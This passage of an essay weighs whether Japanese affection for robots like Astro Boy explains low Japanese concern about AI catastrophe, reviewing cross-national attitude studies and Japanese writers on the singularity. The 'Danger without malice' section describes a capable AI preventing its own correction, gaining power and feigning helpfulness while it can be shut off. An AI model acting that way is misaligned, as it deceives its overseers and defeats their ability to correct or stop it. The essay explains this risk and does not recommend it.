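To measure deeper unease, Nomura and colleagues asked whether developing humanoid robots was blasphemous, was a blasphemy against nature, or required knowledge that humans shouldn't seek. If the religious half of the friendly-robot explanation is right, and Christianity makes humanlike machines seem sinful while Shinto doesn't, the British should have scored higher than the Japanese. Nomura and colleagues found no difference between the countries. A comparison with the United States might have given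 a different result, since Americans are more religious than the British.

One of the 30 statements, that humanoid robots would one day dominate society, came close to AI doom concern. Nomura and colleagues left it out of their measures because it was related to hopes as well as to both kinds of worry, so they didn't report whether the Japanese or the British were more likely to expect robots to take over.

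Diana and colleagues compared Japan with the Netherlands in two online experiments, each with about 80 people from each country. They concluded that the Japanese had more positive attitudes towards robots on a questionnaire but not on an implicit test. The questionnaire evidence is weak. Nationality accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation in scores in each experiment, and the p-values, 0.051 and 0.086, were both above the usual threshold of 0.05. The clearest difference concerned emotions in the first experiment and interacting with robots in the second. In the second experiment, they reported nearly identical average totals, 36.3 for the Japanese and 36.1 for the Dutch.

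On the implicit test, people in both countries slightly preferred humans to robots. The Japanese preference was weaker in the first experiment (0.19, against 0.33 for the Dutch) and a little stronger in the second (0.29 against 0.25), but neither difference was significant. Dutch people who gave more negative answers on the questionnaire also showed a stronger preference for humans on the test, but the two measures were unrelated among Japanese people. Any conclusion about how Japanese people feel about robots therefore depends on which measure one trusts.

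*How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?* (Zeng, Fechner and colleagues, 2026) found people in Japan less welcoming of robots than people in Germany. In the study, 176 people in Germany and 169 in Japan saw a picture of a cleaning robot about a metre tall and were asked to imagine meeting it in public. They then answered questions on a scale from 1 to 7, including whether they would accept such robots in their city.

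| Response to the cleaning robot | Germany | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | 5.74 | 5.44 |
| Trust | 5.25 | 5.00 |
| Enjoyment | 4.81 | 5.07 |
| Joy | 4.44 | 4.00 |
| Fear | 2.21 | 2.77 |
| Physical threat | 2.52 | 3.27 |
| Emotional threat | 2.38 | 3.19 |

The differences in fear and threat are larger than the difference in acceptance, and they are the opposite of what the friendly-robot explanation predicts. But both groups accepted the robot, and neither was very afraid of it. Japanese answers were closer than German ones to 4, the middle of the scale, for every item in the table except enjoyment. A habit of avoiding extreme answers would make the Japanese look both less accepting and more frightened, so the real difference in fear may be smaller. Such a habit wouldn't explain why the Japanese expected to enjoy the encounter more.

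Kanya (2024) compared Japan with Austria in a diploma thesis, *Cultural Variations in Human-Agent Interaction*, and also failed to confirm that Japan is friendlier to robots. Kanya did find that people in the two countries saw robots in service roles differently, but left the reason to later research.

Few of these participants had a real robot in front of them. In *Perception and Acceptability of Robots in the First Time Interaction*, Haring (2015) introduced 20 students in Tokyo and 22 in Sydney to Robi, a small talking humanoid that none of them had met. The students rated Robi when they first saw it and after each of two sessions, in which some interacted with it and others watched.

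Both groups liked Robi a lot, and equally. After the second session, the Japanese students rated it safer than the Australians did. They also rated it less intelligent than the Australians did at first sight and more intelligent after seeing it at work, though the differences in intelligence ratings were only borderline significant. Haring compared the countries on five qualities in three rounds of ratings, so one or two of the 15 comparisons could easily have shown a difference by chance. The difference in safety was the strongest (p = 0.01), but it grew as the students got to know the robot. An expectation formed in childhood should have appeared when they first saw it.

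### The size and direction of the differences

The table converts some of the results into standard deviations to make them easier to compare. A plus sign means the Japanese were warmer, and a minus sign means they were cooler.

| Comparison | Question | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| United States, male university staff (MacDorman and colleagues) | Preference for robots or people | +0.4 |
| Same | Warmth towards robots | +0.3 |
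| United States, many Aibo enthusiasts (Bartneck and colleagues) | Interacting with robots | −0.4 |
| Same | Robots' influence on society | −0.4 |
| Britain (Nomura and colleagues) | Negative feelings about humanoids | +0.7 |
| Netherlands (Diana and colleagues) | Attitude scale as a whole | +0.3 |
| Germany (Zeng and colleagues) | Accepting a cleaning robot | −0.2 |
| Same | Feeling emotionally threatened by it | −0.6 |

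The findings conflict, and no single explanation reconciles them. The Japanese may be warmer towards humanlike robots in particular. The results from Britain and those of Castelo and Sarvary fit this, and the German study doesn't contradict it, because it used a cleaning machine. This would also fit the friendly-robot explanation, since Astro Boy is humanlike. But Robi is a humanoid too, and students in Tokyo liked it no more than students in Sydney did.

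Even where Japanese people do like robots more than Americans do, the difference is small compared with the gap in nervousness about AI. If nervousness follows a bell curve in both countries, the Ipsos figures of 31 per cent in Japan and 64 per cent in the United States imply a difference of about 0.85 of a standard deviation. The university staff in the two countries differed by less than half as much in their liking for robots. If the public resembles them, fondness for robots could explain at most about half of the gap in nervousness, and only if that fondness carried over fully to AI.

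### Who answered, and what they pictured

None of these samples represents a whole country, because they consist of students, university staff, Aibo enthusiasts and people who take online surveys. Dropouts can also distort the results. Diana and colleagues recruited 389 people in Japan and 280 in the Netherlands, but excluded 210 of the Japanese and 60 of the Dutch because their data were incomplete. If people who found robots boring or unpleasant were more likely to give up, the remaining Japanese would appear to like robots more than the full group did.

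Translation is another problem. Bartneck and colleagues translated the Japanese questionnaire into six languages, had it translated back and revised it several times. This catches mistakes in meaning but may miss differences in strength, such as a word for "uneasy" that sounds mild in one language and alarming in another. The part of the scale about emotions, which produced Japan's most negative result relative to other countries, is also the least reliable. It has only three statements, and its Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently a set of questions captures one thing, is 0.60. Many researchers won't use a set that scores below 0.70.

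People also picture different things when they read the word "robot". Nomura and colleagues showed no pictures and defined "humanoid" only before the questions on humanoids. MacDorman and colleagues tried to combine their questions on preference and warmth into a single score, but the answers were almost unrelated (alpha was 0.04). Several participants who used robots in their laboratories said they had first thought of programmable equipment. They could feel cold towards such a machine and still prefer it to people because it was fun to program.

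The answer can also depend on what robots are compared with. American staff were more likely than Japanese staff to say that people are more threatening than robots, even though they also rated robots as less safe. MacDorman and colleagues suggest crime as a possible reason, since the murder rate in the United States was about five times Japan's in 2005. Americans may seem relaxed about robots when asked this question because they find strangers more frightening.

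### Why a national difference can't identify the cause

Even if every study had found the Japanese warmer toward robots, this would not show that the comic *Astro Boy* was responsible, because Japan differs from the United States in many ways. For example, it has more robots in its factories and a tradition of retraining workers when machines take over their tasks. In a comparison of two countries, everything that is higher in the warmer country correlates perfectly with warmth, so *Astro Boy*, factory robots and rice consumption would all fit the data equally well.

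Culture could also produce both the stories and the attitudes. *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) opens with *Sayonara*, a 2015 Japanese film in which a robot keeps a dying woman company and reads her poems. The paper contrasts it with darker American films and suggests that a country's stories reflect how its people think about themselves and their surroundings. On this view, people who see themselves as closely connected to the world around them will write gentler stories about robots and feel gentler towards robots, so taking away the stories might change their attitudes very little.

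Ge and colleagues tested the idea on Chinese and American respondents, but not Japanese ones. Chinese respondents placed less importance on controlling AI, and more on connecting with it, than European Americans did. African Americans fell between the two groups or resembled both, although they had grown up in the same country as the European Americans and presumably with many of the same films. This suggests that something other than a nation's fiction affects what people want from AI.

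Some researchers have used exposure to robots, including robots in the media, to explain opposite findings about Japanese attitudes. Bartneck and colleagues thought exposure might make the Japanese more aware of robots' shortcomings, and so more concerned. Diana and colleagues, who found slightly more positive attitudes, thought it might make robots seem a natural part of society. Both effects are plausible and could occur in the same person. But if exposure can explain warmth and worry equally well, neither result is evidence for it. The friendly-robot explanation specifically predicts that more exposure to Japanese stories about robots leads to more warmth.

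### Do people who know more fictional robots like robots more?

To test that prediction, researchers have to compare people within a country. Haring, Mougenot and colleagues (2014), in *Cultural Differences in Perception and Attitude towards Robots*, designed their comparison of Europe and Japan to account for earlier exposure to robots through the media and personal experience. Separating the two matters because someone who has read many robot comics may have no experience with real robots.

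MacDorman and colleagues asked participants how often they had read about robots, watched programmes or attended events about them, touched them, and built or programmed them, then combined the answers into one score. Participants with higher scores liked robots slightly more, relative to humans, in both Japan (a correlation of 0.15) and the United States (0.13). In Japan, they also associated robots slightly less with weapons (−0.14).

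These links are too weak to explain much. Even if the Japanese men's average exposure were a full standard deviation above the American men's, and exposure really did cause liking, a correlation of 0.15 would predict a difference in liking of only 0.15 standard deviations, less than half the gap that MacDorman and colleagues found. The exposure score also mixes comics and films with news articles and laboratory work, so the share due to fiction could be smaller. But the score covers only the previous year, while the friendly-robot explanation is about childhood, so a professor who loved *Doraemon* at seven but had no exposure to robots in the past year would score zero.

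In the same study, participants who said they weren't at all familiar with robots felt much warmer towards them than the others did (1.53 versus 0.45). That gap is about twice the one between Japanese and American men. MacDorman and colleagues suggest that people without experience of robots may think of the ones in popular culture, which have personalities, while people with experience think of machines. If so, fiction makes people feel warmly about robots, but perhaps only until they have experience with real ones. The warmest participants had also read and watched the least about robots in the past year, so any influence from fiction must have come from very few stories or from ones they encountered long before.

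*The Hollywood Robot Syndrome* (Sundar et al., 2016), one of two studies that asked directly about fictional characters, surveyed several hundred older adults. Those who could recall more robots from films and other media were less anxious about robots. Those who recalled humanlike robots, or robots they sympathised with, also had more positive attitudes. The link between recall and lower anxiety is the opposite of what we would expect if Hollywood had taught Westerners to fear robots, as is often supposed.

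In *Optimus Primed*, Banks (2020) asked people to recall robot characters and describe what they thought robots were like, then had them evaluate a real robot. The characters they recalled were largely unrelated to their ideas of what a robot is, but people who felt more sympathy for fictional robots tended to judge the real one more favorably. This supports a modest version of the friendly-robot explanation, in which likeable characters such as Astro Boy make people feel warmer toward robots, but their stories teach people little about machines.

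All of these findings are correlations, so liking robots could be the cause rather than the effect. People who already like robots watch more films about them, remember the characters better and feel sorry for them more easily. Bartneck and colleagues recognised the same problem with Aibo. Members of the online groups had more positive attitudes than other participants, but they could have joined because they liked robots or come to like robots after joining. Among people who had played with an Aibo, owning one made no further difference to their attitudes.

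Statistical methods can sometimes suggest the direction of influence. Zeng and colleagues used an algorithm that searches for the causal order that best fits a set of survey answers. It placed experience with robots before trust, fear and acceptance. In Japan, fear directly reduced acceptance of the cleaning robot, whereas in Germany the algorithm detected no reliable direct effect. Such methods usually assume that no unmeasured factor influences several of the answers at once. That assumption is doubtful for fiction, because parents who like technology may buy robot comics for their children and also pass on their own optimism.

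Japanese evidence of this kind is scarce. Koga, Persson and Laaksoharju compared Japan and Sweden, asking about the influence of films and anime, and found more similarities than differences between the countries. MacDorman and colleagues describe interviews in which Japanese robotics professors and students said comic-book heroes had drawn them to the subject as children. Other Japanese researchers doubted these accounts.

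### What experiments can show

Experiments assign stories to people at random, which avoids the problem of who chooses to watch what. Experiments are fairly rare in research on public attitudes to AI. In Biały and colleagues' review, about 12 per cent of the studies were survey experiments, and about 10 per cent compared countries.

In the experiment reported in *Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots* (Mara and Appel, 2015), people who had read a science fiction story before meeting a humanlike robot found it less eerie than people who hadn't. So fiction can change how people react to a robot, at least for a few minutes. The participants were visitors to a museum in Austria, which suggests that a story can have this effect on people who aren't Japanese and didn't grow up with *Astro Boy*.

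Researchers could test the friendly-robot explanation with the stories its proponents mention. They could show some Japanese and American adults a friendly episode of *Astro Boy*, others an episode in which robots revolt, and others a cartoon without robots. A month later, they would ask the participants about robots in a seemingly unrelated survey. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two of these groups, they would need about 390 people in each. They could also compare the stories' effects in the two countries. If the friendly episode improved Americans' attitudes toward robots as much as it improved Japanese attitudes, its effect would not depend on a Japanese background.

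Showing people a single episode is a poor test of how watching throughout childhood affects them, though. The effect of one episode could fade within days, or a small effect could build up over hundreds of episodes. Adults in Japan also already know the characters, so another episode might change nothing even if the first fifty had changed a lot.

The spread of Japanese cartoons abroad offers a more realistic test. *Doraemon* became popular in several other countries, including Thailand and Spain, years after it did in Japan. Researchers could compare people who were young children when it arrived with people who were already teenagers. They would need to make the same comparison in a country where the series arrived later or never caught on, because younger people often differ from older ones in their attitudes to technology anyway. If Spaniards who grew up with *Doraemon* like robots more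 than slightly older Spaniards do, and the comparison country has no such age gap, the series probably contributed to the difference.

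## From liking robots to discounting warnings about superintelligence

Someone can love Astro Boy and still find warnings about superintelligence convincing, because the warnings don't assume that machines are unfriendly. This makes the step from liking robots to discounting the warnings the weakest in the friendly-robot explanation. Japanese writing on the subject doesn't fit the explanation either, since some of the researchers who speak most warmly of living with AI also think it could be catastrophic. Fondness for robots may instead make it seem less terrible for machines to end up in charge.

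### Danger without malice

The standard warning, which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed, starts from the problem that people can't specify exactly what they want, so they give a machine a goal that only roughly matches it. Suppose a company tells an AI system to reduce the number of complaints it receives. A weak system might hide the complaints form, and somebody would notice and put it back. A much more capable system could predict this correction and would have a reason to prevent it, since restoring the form would bring more complaints. Copies of itself, money and influence over anyone who might interfere would help it do so. Almost any goal gives a system similar reasons to survive and gain power, an idea known as instrumental convergence. If the system is far more capable than people, they may be unable to stop it.

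This argument doesn't require the system to dislike anybody, or to have feelings at all. Doraemon's kindness to Nobita is good evidence about Doraemon, but not about a machine that other people built for another purpose. Even a long record of helpfulness from the same machine wouldn't prove that it had the right goal, because a system with the wrong goal that understood its situation would also be helpful for as long as people could switch it off.

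A reader who grew up with Astro Boy can follow this reasoning. Hatano (2016), in *SINGULARITYと法* ("The singularity and the law"), called Astro his generation's model of a robot AI, but rejected the reassurance that engineers can just build friendliness into machines. He wrote that they might succeed at first, but that an AI that developed beyond human control might not stay friendly. People can't exchange feelings with insects or fungi, and he expected a similar gap between people and AI. He found too little in the comic to guarantee that even Astro would stay on the side of justice.

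### How affection might lower someone's guard

Affection for robots could still influence how people respond to the argument that superintelligence is dangerous. Someone who pictures Doraemon when they hear it may feel that it is wrong before examining any of its steps.

At a Tokyo event in July 2025, Hitoshi Matsubara, an AI researcher known for his work on programs that play shogi, or Japanese chess, recalled how Hiroshi Yamakawa had asked him to sign a statement in favour of humans and AIs living in symbiosis. According to *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report*, he "almost reflexively said yes", which he attributed to his childhood exposure to Astro Boy. This is better evidence than most of what proponents cite, because Matsubara was describing his own reaction rather than offering a theory about the Japanese. But the statement also called for averting catastrophic risks, so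 while Astro Boy seems to have made him quick to accept a partnership with AI, his example doesn't show that it made him dismiss the danger.

Matsubara also recalled a time when people were hostile to AI. While shogi programs were weak, people looked down on them and on the researchers who built them. When the programs became strong enough to challenge human players, some researchers received threats. Professionals now study with the programs, and Sota Fujii, the first player to hold eight major titles, trains on a powerful computer he built himself. Matsubara considers this a model for living with AI. But the threats came when the machines were catching up with people, which is the stage that matters most for superintelligence. It was also easy for people to live with the programs afterward, because a shogi program has no further aims once it can beat everyone.

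Seeing a mind in a machine can also cause fear. In *AI 脅威論の正体と人と AI との共生* ("What lies behind the AI threat, and coexistence between people and AI"), Satoshi Kurihara argues that people judge machines more by their appearance than by how they work. He says Roomba vacuum cleaners and Aibo robot dogs seem conscious to most people, and he thinks this leads them to imagine that the machines might hurt them. He offers no data, but if he is right, animism could make people more afraid of AI.

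Nobody seems to have measured how closely fondness for robots and worry about superintelligence go together in the same people. Suppose the correlation is −0.3, which would be a fairly strong link for attitudes of this kind. In the study by MacDorman and colleagues, the Japanese men's preference for robots was about 0.4 standard deviations above the American men's. The predicted difference in worry would be:

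0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 standard deviations

If 50 per cent of Americans were worried about an AI takeover, about 45 per cent of Japanese people would be. Fondness for robots could therefore make a small difference to Japanese opinion, but it would hardly lead the public to dismiss the warnings.

### Would a machine with a spirit be on our side?

The animist version of the explanation doesn't depend on fondness. The organisers of the 2023 Japan AI Alignment Conference didn't spell out how Buddhist and Shinto ideas would lead someone to expect a superintelligence that is aligned by default, but the reasoning might go like this:

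1. Humans aren't the only beings with minds or spirits, so a superintelligence will have one too.
2. Beings with spirits belong to the same community as people.
3. Members of this community live in harmony if they treat one another properly.
4. A superintelligence that people treat properly will therefore treat them well.

The first step is doubtful, because a system might outwit everyone without being conscious. But the argument fails mainly at the third step. Some people commit murder even though they are conscious, belong to a community and have been treated well. In Japanese legend, discarded tools with souls ate people. The standard warning is that a superintelligence would be dangerous because of its goals, and being conscious wouldn't give it any particular goals.

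The argument needs a further premise, perhaps that a sufficiently intelligent mind will come to want what is good. Bostrom denies this in his "orthogonality thesis", which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Yamakawa takes the premise seriously but doesn't assume it. His *Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches* lists, as a research topic, the possibility that a superintelligence would naturally pursue truth, beauty and goodness. His *Proposing a Vision for the "Necessary Alliance for Intelligence Advancement"* (2025) introduces a "Benevolent Convergence Hypothesis", on which advanced AI may converge on benevolent values under certain conditions. This hypothesis is much weaker than the claim that AI will be aligned by default. It also doesn't depend on Shinto, because a Western philosopher who thinks that intelligent beings discover moral truths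 and act on them could reach the same conclusion.

A superintelligence might instead keep people around because they are useful or interesting. Yamakawa has suggested that AIs could learn from human culture and from the robustness that living things have developed over long periods. But his research programme also includes estimating when AI would no longer need humans, and people would presumably be in danger from then on. Hatano hoped, in what he presented as a personal daydream, that a superintelligence would be curious enough to observe humans instead of exterminating them immediately, provided they didn't start a nuclear war that endangered it too.

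Participants at the July 2025 event used Shinto differently. They wanted many AIs with different values instead of one superintelligence that rules everything, and compared them to Shinto's "eight million gods", a traditional phrase for a countless multitude. This is a better argument because no single AI has to be kind if the others can restrain it. But Kurihara's discussion of stock markets suggests how it could go wrong. One trading program's selling can trigger selling by others until prices collapse, even though each program follows its instructions and no designer intended the collapse. Rival AIs could also restrain one another without protecting humans, much as the United States and the Soviet Union avoided fighting each other directly while wars between their allies killed millions.

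People can want symbiosis with AI without believing that it will happen by itself. *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (2025) offers principles for humans and superintelligence to share, but says there is "no guarantee" of harmony between them and gives this as the reason both sides should work on alignment.

### The "2045 problem"

The friendly-robot explanation predicts that Japanese audiences will welcome optimism about the singularity and be indifferent to warnings about it. This is hard to test partly because "singularity" can refer to very different futures. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) distinguishes a singularity in which AI becomes one of the greatest threats to human existence from one in which people merge with technology and become superintelligent themselves.

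Japanese readers could find both the hopes and the fears in translation. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil's optimistic book, *The Singularity Is Near*, came out in Japanese in 2007. James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, which is about how AI could end humanity, followed in 2015, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2017. Kurzweil's book therefore had a head start of about eight years, but seems to have gained little from it. In *人類とICTの未来* ("The future of humanity and ICT"), an editorial for a Japanese computing magazine, Masahiko Tsukamoto (2015) wrote that the singularity was relatively popular in the West but not well known in Japan, where it attracted hardly any research funding. This slow start is hard to explain if Astro Boy had prepared the Japanese to welcome the idea.

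Interest seems to have grown quickly around that time. Dentsu-ho's *The Grand Hypothesis of "Singularity"* (November 2015) suggested that many more people now recognised the number 2045, the year for which Kurzweil had predicted the singularity. People in Japan often called the singularity the "2045 problem", just as they had called the millennium computer bug the "2000 problem". Takuya Matsuda had used the phrase as the title of a 2013 book.

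*The year 2045, when computers will surpass humankind* (Matsuda, 2014) describes Kurzweil's hope that people would upload their minds to computers and become immortal, but also the possibility that computers would rule or destroy humanity, as in the *Terminator* films. Matsuda expected AI to replace office workers too fast for them to retrain, while a few people kept the profits. The Japanese title of another of his articles, *Future of Human and ICT* (2014), ends with a pun on two words pronounced *kyōi*, one meaning "wonder" and the other "threat".

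Matsuda didn't expect AI to be aligned by default, either. He thought its values would depend on who taught it, so Western teachers would produce an AI with Christian values and Chinese teachers one that put China at the centre of the world. He concluded that Japan might need to develop its own AI with a Japanese spirit. The proposal is odd, but he was right that intelligence doesn't come with a particular set of values.

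Much of the public discussion was about work. Matsuo and Nishida (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics*, reported that the media regularly discussed whether AI would take many people's jobs. They also mentioned the research institute founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and persistent advocate of AI doom arguments, so the warnings had reached Japan's AI researchers by then. In a book published the same year, the economist Tomohiro Inoue predicted severe unemployment from AI and called for a basic income. He still listed these concerns in *2050年の未来社会における仕事の在り方* ("Work in the society of 2050"), his slides for a government meeting.

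Some writers included loss of control in the 2045 problem, as well as unemployment. Hatano described the problem as a question of how people could respond if AI became autonomous and escaped human control, and Matsuda discussed extinction in a talk about it. Worry about jobs alone wouldn't amount to concern about AI catastrophe, and a defender of the friendly-robot explanation could say that the Japanese fear unemployment precisely because they don't expect anything worse.

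Toru Nishigaki, a Japanese scholar of information, rejected both the hopes and the fears about superintelligence. According to Katsuya Yamamoto's review of his *AI Genron* (2018), Nishigaki sees a fundamental difference between living things and machines. Living things change the rules by which they act, in ways no observer can fully predict, while machines follow rules that come from outside. He therefore doesn't think machines will truly surpass human intelligence. He traces belief in the singularity to Judaism and Christianity, with their creator god, their faith in reason and their idea of a chosen people. He worries instead that a rich minority could control AI in secret, present its answers as the words of an oracle and avoid responsibility for the results.

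Nishigaki would probably seem calm in a survey about AI takeover, but for almost the opposite reason to the one in the friendly-robot explanation. He doesn't see machines as fellow beings, and he is as sceptical of Kurzweil's promises as of the warnings. His argument doesn't refute the standard warning, though, because a machine can do terrible damage while following rules that people gave it. Like Joi Ito's theory about robots, his account of where the singularity idea came from attributes Western beliefs about machines to monotheism, and it needs the same kind of evidence.

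In April 2024 NTT and the Yomiuri Shimbun group issued a much more public warning. They are Japan's largest telecommunications company and its largest newspaper, according to Morris (2024) in *'Social order could collapse, resulting in wars'*. In their *Joint Proposal on Shaping Generative AI* (NTT, 2024), the companies said that humans cannot fully control generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. They warned that in the worst case democracy and social order could collapse and wars could follow.

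They feared that AI would flood the public with convincing falsehoods, that websites competing for attention would spread them, and that journalists and researchers would lose the rewards that keep information reliable. They weren't worried about a superintelligence with goals of its own. They wanted enforceable laws on the use of generative AI in elections and security, and stronger copyright protection, in which a newspaper has an obvious interest. They also recommended several AIs of equal rank that keep one another in check, but they didn't mention Shinto's eight million gods. The statement is evidence that respectable Japanese institutions can be alarmed about AI, but not that they fear an AI catastrophe.

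### Partnership as an answer to danger

Yamakawa's work shows most clearly that someone can speak of coexistence with AI and still be seriously concerned about it. With Hayashi and Okamoto, he has proposed a research field called Post-Singularity Symbiosis, for a world in which people share the planet with a superintelligence they can't control. Their 2024 paper, *Toward the Post-Singularity Symbiosis Research*, warns that such a system might put its own preservation above human values, creating catastrophic risks. Okamoto describes the field as an attempt to make an existential catastrophe less likely by a different route from conventional alignment research.

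In his longer proposal, Yamakawa accepted instrumental convergence as a premise and called the new field an attempt to build "humanity's last bastion of survival". He wanted people to regard AI as a partner rather than an enemy. But he also suggested studying weapons that could attack a superintelligence, such as a worldwide electromagnetic pulse, and bluffing about how many kill switches people have, though he warned that such methods could destroy trust. He acknowledged that being Japanese had undoubtedly influenced his ideas.

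In June 2025 he announced *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto* (2025), the statement Matsubara signed. Its supporters endorse a future in which humans and AIs protect each other's well-being and avert catastrophic risks. The announcement drew on Japan's tradition of welcoming robots as companions to propose an alternative to controlling AI, but it also called uncontrollable AI an "unprecedented threat". Early signers included the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy and Satoshi Hase, whose novel *Beatless* treats affection for a robot as a weakness that a machine can exploit.

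One reader objected that living as equals with a superintelligence would first require solving the alignment or control problem. Another replied that the manifesto implies more spending on that problem, and that people should also look for ways to flourish if control fails. That is a sensible reason to study symbiosis, but it makes symbiosis partly a backup plan.

Shoka Kadoi, who had asked on an online forum how to promote AI alignment in Japan, also combined warmth with concern. Nearly a year and a half later, Kadoi wrote in the same discussion that there seemed to be an expectation in Japan, reflected in some science fiction animation, that people could build an affinity with AI and robots. Kadoi shared this expectation and connected it with Japan's animist and polytheistic background. But Kadoi also welcomed cooperation among Japan's new alignment and AI safety organisations for "humanity's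 survival". Someone who thought superintelligence would be aligned by default would have little reason to want such organisations.

The philosopher Yasuo Deguchi also starts from a fear of domination. Kyoto University introduces his book on becoming best friends with AI by asking whether AI will dominate humans or become their slave, and Deguchi proposes friendship as an alternative to both.

These people are unusual because they have thought about superintelligence at length, and Yamakawa believes that Japanese culture leads others to underestimate the risks. They still show that someone can accept everything the friendly-robot explanation claims about Japanese culture and be very worried, though not how common this combination of attitudes is.

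Defenders of the explanation could reply that friendly robots affect how bad losing control to AI seems, not how likely it seems. Concern about AI doom covers disempowerment as well as extinction. Yamakawa's plan, presented in July 2025, moves from human-led to AI-led governance, and several of his draft principles for human survival begin "Even under the control of AI". In another paper, on what he calls a "life revolution", he argues that life, including humanity's information and activities, is more likely to last if digital life takes over the dominant position from humans. Many people who worry about AI doom would consider that takeover the catastrophe they fear.

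The most plausible link between liking robots and discounting warnings about superintelligence is that a person who grew up with Astro Boy may find it easier to imagine a good life in a world that machines run. To test this, pollsters in Japan and the United States could ask people how likely they think it is that AI will one day govern humanity and, separately, how bad that would be. If friendly robots have this effect, the two countries should differ more on the second question than on the first, and Japanese people who like robots should be less troubled by the prospect than those who don't. Existing polls don't separate the two questions.

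### What researchers said after hearing the case

The Japan AI Alignment Conference offers a rough test of how Japanese researchers react when somebody explains the warnings to them in person. Of its 65 participants, 27 were from Japan, 21 were from the West and 17 attended online. In a survey afterwards, nearly all the respondents from Japan said they knew more about alignment than before. When asked how the event had affected their thinking, most respondents expressed urgency and concern and said they wanted to direct their research towards the problem.

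The friendly-robot explanation predicts a cooler response, but the sample is too small and unusual to count heavily against it. If all 27 participants from Japan had answered, and 14 of them had expressed concern, the margin of error would run from about 34 to 69 per cent even for a random sample. This sample was far from random, because the organisers invited people who seemed likely to be interested, and those who came gave up a weekend to hear about alignment. They may also have said what they thought their hosts wanted to hear.

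Some of the interest lasted. Participants helped set up an online discussion group on alignment in Japan that soon had nearly 150 members, and Araya, which co-hosted the event, hired at least one researcher to work on the subject full time. Several participants had trouble with the ideas, which the organisers attributed to differences in language and basic assumptions. But if the Japanese participants did arrive expecting a superintelligence to be aligned by default, two days of talks still left most survey respondents worried.

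## Other explanations, and how to tell them apart

Most researchers who answered the conference survey were worried once someone had explained the warnings to them. This suggests that Japan may be calm simply because few people there have heard the warnings. Hardly anyone in Japan makes a living by spreading them, and most of the debate takes place in English. Other explanations would apply even to people who know the warnings well. For example, a secure job might make any new machine seem less threatening.

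### Few people to raise the alarm

When the head of an AI company says that AI could wipe out humanity, newspapers report it, partly because people who sell a product rarely warn that it is dangerous. Japan has few companies at the frontier of AI, so it has few insiders whose warnings would be national news.

Japan also has few people working on AI safety. Esa Koskinen, a volunteer director of AI Safety Tokyo, looked into the field's finances in 2026 and found that volunteers run most of the groups. People close to Koskinen had submitted 20 to 25 grant applications that year and won only small sums for hiring venues. Researchers come to Japan from abroad, work for about six months, find that nobody will pay them and leave the field.

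Koskinen describes existential risk from AI as "almost unheard of" among Japanese politicians and the public, and thinks many decision-makers would like to learn more but can't find enough material in Japanese. Koskinen was trying to raise about $2.1 million, and so had a reason to stress how neglected the subject is. The same groups held about 80 events in a year, so the subject does get some attention.

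The government has much more money. According to Koskinen, the Japan AI Safety Institute has a budget of about $56 million and had 31 staff in April 2026, and the prime minister wants it to grow to about 200. The institute has published guides to testing AI but no evaluations of the most advanced models, and it gives no grants. Japan could therefore have a large official safety institute and still have almost nobody warning the public about superintelligence.

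Ipsos (2025) gives the language explanation some support. The six most nervous countries that year were Australia, India, Canada, the United States, Ireland and Britain, at 61 to 67 per cent. English is the main language in five of them and a major language of the press in India. But most of this pattern is older than the public debate about extinction. Ipsos' *Global Opinions and Expectations about Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports interviews from late 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and Americans, Australians, Britons and Canadians were already well above the average of 39 per cent.

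Italy is also a problem for the language explanation. AI products made 26 per cent of Italians nervous in late 2021 and 50 per cent in mid-2023, although Italians get most of their news in Italian. In Japan, the share rose from 20 to 23 per cent. Something other than the language barrier must have kept Japanese people calm during those eighteen months.

Deference to superiors, which is on Yamakawa's list, could mute public debate without changing what anyone privately thinks. A junior researcher whose professor thinks superintelligence is science fiction has a good reason to keep quiet, and a journalist who interviews the professor won't hear the junior's opinion. Deference therefore can't explain low nervousness in an anonymous online poll. It should also spread concern once enough senior people are worried. Nobody seems to have measured either effect among Japanese AI researchers.

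### Jobs that feel safe

Workers have less to fear from automation when their employer is short of staff and would rather move them to another department than dismiss them. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Labour Market in Japan* presents this as a possible reason why fewer people seem to lose their jobs to AI in Japan. Large Japanese companies traditionally hire people for a long career rather than a particular post and rotate them between posts, and a shrinking population has left many employers short of workers.

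The evidence on job losses is mixed. Among workers in finance and insurance companies that had adopted AI, 12.9 per cent in Japan knew of a colleague who had lost a job because of it, compared with 20.4 per cent in the other countries surveyed. In manufacturing, the figures were almost the same, at 15.0 per cent in Japan and 14.7 per cent elsewhere.

Expectations about employment fit the explanation better. In late 2021, Ipsos asked people which areas of life AI would change most for them and their families. Only 11 per cent in Japan chose employment, the lowest share in 28 countries, compared with 27 per cent in the United States. In a later survey covered by Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), more than 60 per cent of respondents in Japan and South Korea expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminates, while 67 per cent of Americans expected it to eliminate jobs.

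But Japanese workers at companies that use AI are more worried about their own jobs than their counterparts in other countries. In finance, 73.8 per cent were worried about losing their job to AI within ten years, compared with 68.0 per cent elsewhere. In manufacturing, the figures were 71.3 and 65.8 per cent. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the OECD took the foreign figures from a 2022 survey and the Japanese ones from 2024, and ChatGPT came out in between. Workers in the other countries might also have been more worried by 2024.

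Even if Japanese workers do feel more secure in their jobs, this explanation has the same gap as the one about friendly robots. Job security removes one reason to dislike AI but doesn't make an AI takeover less likely. It could lower concern about catastrophe only if people form a general impression of AI from its effect on their own lives and then judge warnings of catastrophe by that impression.

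If that happens, permanent employees in short-staffed Japanese companies should be the calmest, and people on insecure contracts the most anxious. The OECD found part of this pattern in a survey that didn't ask about superintelligence. Japanese AI users as a whole were more likely to expect AI to create jobs than to destroy them, but those with low incomes or insecure contracts were more likely to expect losses.

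### A diagnosis of pessimism

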